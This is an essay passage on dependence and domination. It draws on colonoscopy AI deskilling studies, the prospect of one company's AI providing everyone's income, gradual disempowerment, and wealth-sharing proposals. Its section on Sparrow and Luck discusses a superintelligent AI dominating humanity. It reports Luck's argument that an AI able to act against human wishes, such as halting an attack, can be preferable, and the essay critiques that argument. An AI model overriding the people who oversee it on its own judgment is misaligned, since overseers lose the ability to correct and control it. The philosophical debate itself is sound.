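Skill loss can harm people even if the provider has no power to abuse. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel), and they averaged 28 years' experience. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the screen. They used it only on some days, so the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it.

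In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, on days without the tool, the figure was 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. If the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas, the harm fell on their patients, who relied on them and may not have known that they relied on a tool. Kittay describes nested dependencies of this sort, but here any harm began with a provider that has no will of its own and that the clinics could turn off.

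It is unclear whether the tool caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics had room for more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, though they adjusted for age and sex. On days when the tool was running, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, still below the 28.4 per cent they found before they had it. That gap might be due to chance. If it is real, different patients or busier doctors might explain it, but a loss of unaided skill doesn't obviously do so, because the doctors had help on those days.

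The speed of the change is also puzzling. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time is unlikely to explain the fall, since such experienced doctors would not change much in a few months. For the same reason, the doctors are unlikely to have forgotten how to spot an adenoma. More plausibly, as the researchers also suggest, the doctors became less attentive once they were used to the tool. Inattention might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, though a patient whose adenoma was missed would be no better off.

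Two other studies found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at a Japanese centre that had put an AI tool in half of its examination rooms. Doctors' detection rates without the tool did not fall over three years. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of such a tool. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the tool, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. The tool had helped these seven, but they had not learned much from it. After adjustment for differences between patients,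 they were no better at the end than at the start.

The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss like the one in Poland. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes both a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent and a rise to about 31. The Norwegian doctors also lost the tool altogether, whereas the Polish doctors kept switching between working with and without it, which may make it easier to be less careful when the tool is off. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and treats it as an early signal. Relying on a tool may well weaken a skill, but nobody has yet shown that it does so reliably, even in this one task.

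### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies compares people in the dialysis patient's position with equally ill people who can choose among three clinics, so none directly tests whether deep dependence is harmful in itself. Cash and Counseling and the nursing-home experiments compare deeply dependent people who have more control with those who have less. These studies come closest to comparing the patient with the servant in the two-by-two test, although even the agencies and nursing homes had regulators. The couples and the colonoscopy doctors depend less deeply on a partner or tool they can question or do without, and their results suggest that this dependence can itself do some small harm. Nobody has studied people like the walker on the private estate.

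A fair experiment on the servant's position would also be hard to run, because no ethics committee would let researchers put people in the power of an unaccountable master. Evidence about the worst cases will have to come from places like Willowbrook, where the effects of the provider's power can't be separated from the effects of its bad conduct.

Nine months is also a short time in a life of dependence. The people in Cash and Counseling may have enjoyed the arrangement because it was new, and a daughter who is glad of the wages in the first year may be exhausted by the tenth. Mahoney and Putnam (2019) report in *Participant and Caregiver Views of Self-Direction of Home and Community Services* that more than 1.1 million Americans now direct their own care, so researchers could follow some of them for decades. Even then, the answers might be hard to interpret, because someone who has never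 had any say over her care may say she is satisfied because she has learned to expect nothing else.

Results from a few thousand volunteers may not hold for a whole population. If everyone who needed care tried to hire a helper, there might be too few helpers, and the power to dismiss a bad one would be much less useful. Similarly, if 19 doctors become worse at finding adenomas, others can retrain them, but that would be much harder if every doctor had lost the skill, and nobody might notice the loss. People in the trials could also return to an agency whenever they liked. If a whole country relied on one provider for life, its people would have no alternative to return to, and researchers would have no control group.

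## Depending on whoever controls advanced AI

Suppose AI systems do nearly all the paid work in a country, and one company owns them. The company pays every adult £2,500 a month, makes their medicines and runs their schools and railways. A former bookkeeper has more money than when she had a job, and never waits more than a day to see a doctor. No other company could take over, and hardly anyone remembers how to run a hospital without these systems. The company is a unilateral provider, meaning it sets the terms alone and needs little or nothing from the people who depend on it. A state, or an AI system that took orders from nobody, could be in the same position.

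The dialysis patient could not go to another hospital either, but she and her fellow citizens could dismiss the people who ran hers. If the bookkeeper and her neighbours could dismiss the company's directors, she would, like the patient, be deeply dependent on an accountable provider. If they can't, she is closer to the servant at his master's table, although the master needed somebody to cook and the company does not need her.

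Some people who run AI companies share this worry. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), the head of OpenAI fears that a handful of companies or people will control AI, leaving everyone else without a say in how it affects society. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either companies or governments.

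### Who would hold the power

If the directors can tell the AI systems whom to pay, the directors have power over the bookkeeper, and the systems are their tools. If the systems decide whom to pay and nobody can overrule them, the directors may be as dependent on the systems as she is.

On Pettit's definition, only something with a will can dominate anyone. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's conclusion that government by algorithm could reduce domination, because algorithms have no will, leave officials less discretion, and don't get hungry or proud. If software applied one published rule to everybody, the bookkeeper would not have to flatter an official. But Sparks and Jayaram add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, citizens need enough influence over the bank's officials to challenge its decisions. Otherwise the algorithm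 may "simply transmit the will of its creators". The bookkeeper would no longer be exposed to a clerk's bad temper, but would still be subject to directors who can rewrite the software whenever they like.

Hamilton thinks that people are already subject to "digital domination" by advertising and social media companies. He gives the example of someone who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because advertisements on other devices might give the surprise away. The shopper changes his behaviour although the advertisers haven't yet done anything to him. The case is mild and doesn't clearly threaten a basic liberty. It would be much more serious if one of these companies paid the shopper's income and he had some idea which searches it disliked.

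### Sparrow's pets and Luck's God

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that this would be terrible for us even if the computers were kind. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out his argument in steps:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should want nothing to dominate us.
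3. If we should want nothing to dominate us, we should hope that nobody ever builds a superintelligent AI, even a friendly one.
4. So we should hope that nobody ever builds one.

Sparrow takes the first two premises from Pettit and supports the third by arguing that a superintelligent AI could interfere in our choices whenever it liked, and that we would have no reliable control over whether it did. He argues that this would make it a dictator even if it were benevolent. Nor would it be enough for the AI to ask what we wanted and listen to the answer, he says, because we could not overthrow something so much cleverer than we are, the way citizens can ultimately overthrow a government that ignores them. He doubts that engineers could build an AI that could never want to act against us, and he is unsure whether such an AI would count as an agent at all. He adds that we would fail Pettit's eyeball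 test, since we could never meet a superintelligent AI as equals.

Luck replies by applying the same argument to God. A perfectly good God could also interfere in our choices at will, and we could neither overthrow God nor meet God as an equal. If Sparrow is right, we should hope that God doesn't exist. Anyone who hopes that God does exist has to reject one of the premises, and Luck suggests changing the first. He says we should want to be free, but not so free that nobody could dominate us for the right reasons.

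Luck supports this with a story in which AI makes humanity rich and decadent, and people decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten their luxury. The attack goes ahead if the AI can never act against human interests, but an AI that can do so stops it. The second future is better, even though the AI dominates us. He also cites Gheaus's view that parents should keep some power to dominate their children. He claims only that domination is sometimes permissible, not that adults are like children.

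A consistent republican could accept the conclusion about God. But the comparison also treats the AI's goodness as guaranteed, which no real machine's would be. Luck borrows Richard Swinburne's account, in which God's goodness follows from God's perfect knowledge and freedom. Nobody could deduce an AI's goodness from a definition. Engineers would have to test for it, and a dangerous system might pass their tests. We also have to decide whether to build the AI, a choice believers don't face with God. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

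The story about the aliens shows that somebody should be able to stop us from committing atrocities. Republicans already agree, which is why they want police and courts, but they also want those institutions to be answerable. Luck needs a case in which power cannot be made answerable but is still better than no power. His story may be one, because no other civilisation in it could stop humanity. Even so, it justifies only a power to prevent atrocities, which is much narrower than the company's power over the bookkeeper's income and medicine.

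### If people are in charge of the AI

Sparrow's first two premises are about what we should want for ourselves, so they hold whether the bookkeeper depends on an AI or on the company's directors. His reasons for the third premise apply only partly to the directors. The directors can certainly interfere at will, nobody doubts that they are agents, and nobody could suppose that their goodness was built in. Even if the present directors are kind, they will retire, and the bookkeeper knows nothing about their successors.

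But directors are no cleverer than other people, and a court can send them to prison. If the law bound them firmly enough, the bookkeeper could look them in the eye without fear. For a human controller, Sparrow's argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that nobody should hold this power unchecked. The exception is a director whose superintelligent AI obeys him in everything, including a request to protect him from courts and voters. He would be as hard to overthrow as Sparrow's machine and would also have ordinary human failings.

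Luck's defence works less well for the people who control an AI than for an AI itself, because no board of directors reliably knows what is right and its members have interests of their own. The comparison with parents doesn't help either, because Gheaus's defence of parents rests on children's need for intimacy, and people don't need intimacy with the company that pays their income.

### Why institutions have needed people

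The bookkeeper's position could get worse even without a tyrant. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also just by being necessary. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this second kind of influence because we have never seen what happens without it.

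Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent. Businesses therefore need people to make things and to buy them. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which gave many rulers a reason to educate their subjects and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, a government can neglect its citizens without losing much that it needs.

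Suppose a government raises £80 billion a year by taxing people's wages and spending, and £20 billion by taxing AI companies. A decision that drives a tenth of its workers out of their jobs or out of the country costs it about £8 billion a year. If people brought in only £5 billion and AI companies £95 billion, the same decision would cost it £0.5 billion. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on revenue from a source such as oil. A rentier state needs little from taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

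People could lose influence to AI without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country that does the same may fear falling behind its enemies. The loss might not be obvious at first. People might get richer while their share of the economy shrank, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worst case, people could no longer afford land, energy or even food, because AI systems had found more profitable uses for these resources. The paper by Kulveit and colleagues includes a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. If the model is right, good wages wouldn't be reliable evidence that people still had bargaining power.

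### Why the supermarket is a poor comparison

A shopper is safe partly because she can choose among shops, can easily leave any of them, and has money they need. The bookkeeper has lost all three protections. Even the Louisiana cane cutters, who could not easily leave, could withhold their labor when the cane was ripe. A strike by everyone in the bookkeeper's town would not affect the company, because none of them works for it.

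Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes the former US labour secretary Robert Reich as saying that AI companies will need consumers with enough money to buy what AI makes. This suggests that people might still have something to offer as customers. But if a company gives the bookkeeper £100, and she spends it all on the company's own goods, which cost £60 to make, the company gets its £100 back and is left £60 worse off. It would save that £60 if she boycotted its goods and it gave her nothing.

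Reich's point works better if there are several companies. Suppose the government taxes ten of them £10 each and gives her the £100. Whichever company sells her the goods makes £40 on the sale, so each has a reason to treat her well. Together, though, the ten pay £100 in tax, get £100 back, and still have to spend £60 on the goods, so they would all gain if the tax disappeared. Competition would protect her from a rude or careless company, but not from ten companies lobbying against the tax that pays her income.

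### Votes, law, rivals and copies

The bookkeeper still has a vote, and institutions can evidently go on serving people whose labour they don't need. Many democracies treat pensioners well even though they seldom work, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one since. But pensioners' children work and expect to grow old themselves, and Norway still taxes its citizens' wages, so neither case shows what would happen if a state needed almost nobody.

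Votes also have to affect what the government does. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to write and explain laws. Voters might rely on it too. A citizen who gets her news and advice from the company's own systems is in a weak position to judge the company, like the widower who could not tell whether his wife had managed the money well. Many people who depend on a provider may also live abroad and have no vote in the country that regulates it.

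Laws could protect people after they lose their bargaining power, if they pass them while they still have it. For example, a constitution might guarantee everyone an income while their labour is still needed. But those who no longer need people's labour will have to keep promises made by those who did. Amodei proposes safeguards that could partly replace governments' old need for people's consent. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders, and governments could not use them against their own citizens. Anyone facing government action would be entitled to AI advice at least as good as the government's. These proposals would give citizens some power to resist even when nobody needs their labour, though someone would still have to make an armed government obey the courts.

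Competition among AI providers would help too, as long as they don't all depend on one supplier of chips or computing power. But a choice of ten doctors does little for someone whose only income comes from a single payer that can stop paying. Kulveit and colleagues also blame competition for much of the problem, because it pushes each company to replace people before its rivals do.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. A town clinic with its own copy could keep using it even if the developer disliked the town. But the clinic would still need electricity, chips and drugs, and the bookkeeper would still need food. Open weights therefore protect people well against a provider that withdraws its software, but much less against one that controls factories, land or income. Publishing weights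 is also risky, because nobody can recall a published model that turns out to help people make biological weapons.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios such as this one, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while power stations and hospitals still needed human staff, those workers could strike as the cane cutters did. The bookkeeper could not strike and would have to hope the electricians bargained on her behalf.

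### What people would own

Several leaders of AI companies have proposed ways to share the wealth that AI creates. Amodei thinks that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, many people will need long-term income support. He suggests funding it by taxing AI companies or raising the tax on capital gains. A legislature could end such payments, but a company could not do so on its own. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this kind of redistribution shifts the burden from the economy to the state. People would rely on the government instead of employers, and the government would no longer depend on their taxes and would gain power over them.

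Amodei also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give people investments of their own. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's proposals, recommends expanding such accounts even if unemployment is only about 5 per cent. In the United States, these accounts can currently hold index funds but not a stake in AI companies, and Anthropic wants to widen the choice. It would consider a basic income or a national wealth fund if unemployment reached unprecedented levels, but says it is less certain what would work then. Expanding the accounts early matters because people who own shares before they lose their jobs have something to live on if a later government breaks its promises.

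Knight reports that Altman no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough by themselves. He prefers public wealth funds, or "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of the computing power that AI runs on. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's own proposals as early and exploratory. They include a Public Wealth Fund for every citizen, "including those not invested in financial markets" (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). Futurism's *Market Intelligence* objects that the fund would tie the public's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. A tax on AI companies would have much the same weakness, though a government can borrow in a bad year. The same article quotes OpenAI's suggestion that policymakers and AI companies decide together how to start the fund, which would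 give the providers a say in how much they contribute.

Elon Musk expects AI and robots to bring what he calls universal high income. In June 2026, he proposed that the US Treasury send people money directly, and argued that rising productivity could prevent inflation (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy*). He repeated this prediction of high income at the White House in September and added that everyone would have better healthcare (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*). *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* (Barrington, 2026) points out that Musk had become known for cutting federal spending. A later government could cut these payments too.

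| Proposal | Who can stop the payment? | Who can replace the provider? | What do recipients own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-funded income (Amodei) | The legislature | Voters can replace the government, but not the companies | A legal claim, for as long as the law lasts |
| Capital accounts (Amodei, Anthropic) | Companies can cut dividends, but people keep their shares | Shareholders, if people can vote their shares | Investments in their own names |
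| Public wealth fund (Altman, OpenAI) | The legislature or the fund's managers | The fund, if it holds enough voting shares | A stake, though perhaps not one they can sell |
| Basic compute (Altman) | Whoever runs the data centres | Recipients, if they can use their share at another data centre | A right to use computers |
| Treasury payments (Musk) | Congress or the president | Voters can replace the government, but not the companies | Whatever they have saved |

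Knight also quotes Musk as saying there will be "no need to save money", because there will be no poverty. This is poor advice for someone who depends on one payer. With a year's income in the bank, the bookkeeper could criticise the government and still have time to find other support if her payments stopped. Without savings, she could last only a few weeks. Savings gave Adam Smith's masters the same advantage over their workmen.

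Owning part of a company can provide money or control, but a small stake may provide little of either. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes reported talks about giving the government 5 per cent of OpenAI. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) puts the company's value at $850 billion, so 5 per cent would be worth $42.5 billion, or a one-time sum of about $125 for each of some 340 million Americans. The half that Senator Bernie Sanders wants would be worth about $1,250 per person. Even if OpenAI became ten times as valuable, nobody could live for long on either share.

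However, half the shares could give the public a great deal of control if they carried votes and the public could choose who cast them. Five per cent would normally be too little to remove a director. Public ownership might also weaken regulation, because a government that owns shares in a company loses money when it restricts what the company sells, a conflict that Abdullahi raises. President Trump said of public stakes that "the public will become very rich" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), but even a rich public would still need some way to remove the people who ran the company.

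Of these proposals, capital accounts would probably best protect the bookkeeper from losing her income for annoying somebody, especially if she could sell her shares and buy others. They would do little for a child born after the government had handed out the shares, or for someone who had sold hers to pay a debt. A tax-funded income would reach both, as long as the law lasted, so the two proposals are safer together than either is alone. Neither gives recipients the power to replace the provider. That power would have to come from regulation or voting shares.

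People in other countries would have even less protection. Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and AI's benefits among its members and denies the chips to its adversaries. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, and wants membership to become "more and more attractive". Someone whose government stays outside, perhaps for bad reasons, could go without those benefits because of decisions she had no part in. Like the refugees in Butler's work, she would depend on states where she had no right to vote.

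### The June 2026 withdrawal

A provider may itself have to obey someone else. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. An executive order that same month had called for a voluntary system of government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In October, an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice.

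Customers who relied on those models depended on Anthropic, which depended on the Commerce Department. Kittay's account of nested dependencies fits this well. Even sincere promises from Anthropic could not have protected its customers, because the department could make the company break them. A recipient who wants to know who can stop the payment therefore has to look beyond whoever sends it.

The withdrawal also shows that a government can still control an AI company, which should reassure anyone who fears that such companies answer to nobody. But government control did not make Anthropic accountable to its customers. American customers could at least vote against the government later. Foreign customers could not, and were in much the same position as Nicolas Guillou, the judge who lost his accounts because American companies had to obey sanctions.

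In an essay that Fortune covered the day before the withdrawal, Amodei calls for a law that would let the government block dangerous models. The power would cover only four listed risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the law would include safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Whether or not the Commerce Department had good reasons in June, companies and their customers could plan more easily around a power with known limits. By Pettit's standard, the people affected would also need some way to contest its use.

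In 2026, customers could presumably get through a 19-day interruption by using older models or another company's. The same interruption would be far more dangerous if AI ran the hospitals and nobody could run them without it. A dialysis patient who needs three sessions a week would miss about eight sessions.

### Needing AI without shame

On Kittay's view of dependence, the bookkeeper has no reason to be ashamed of living on what AI produces. Nobody else in her country could earn a living without it either, and people have always needed things they could not make for themselves. Care ethicists would ask how the country governs the supply and whether it reaches everyone who needs it.

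Care ethicists might also question parts of the AI companies' own proposals. Anthropic says that "there is dignity in work", although it adds that people are more than their jobs. Kittay's daughter Sesha has never had a job, and her claim to care has never depended on being useful. If AI made everybody economically unnecessary, their moral claims would be as strong as hers is now, but like her they would have nothing to bargain with. Willowbrook showed how badly a state can treat people in that position. The parents and lawyers who changed it still had votes, money and skills that the state needed. If nobody had these things, fewer people would be able to complain on anyone else's behalf.

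Caring for others would also make people less free to object. A mother who criticises the company risks her child's food and medicine as well as her own income. Kittay made the same point about wives who depend on their husbands' wages. One safeguard is to pay each person separately. The Basic Income Earth Network, which published Knight's article, includes this in its definition of a basic income. A mother with her own payment would not have to ask her husband for money, as she might if the company paid only one person in each household.

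Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple whom Luck quotes, said that we want to be "the family pet" and have someone take care of us all the time. A care ethicist need not object to the wish for constant care, because Sesha receives it and nobody should call her a pet. A dog's owner can give it to a stranger, and usually nobody has standing to object, whereas Sesha has relatives who can object for her and courts that can hear them. The bookkeeper would need at least that much protection against whoever supplied her income and medicine, including somebody outside the company who could order it to start paying her again.
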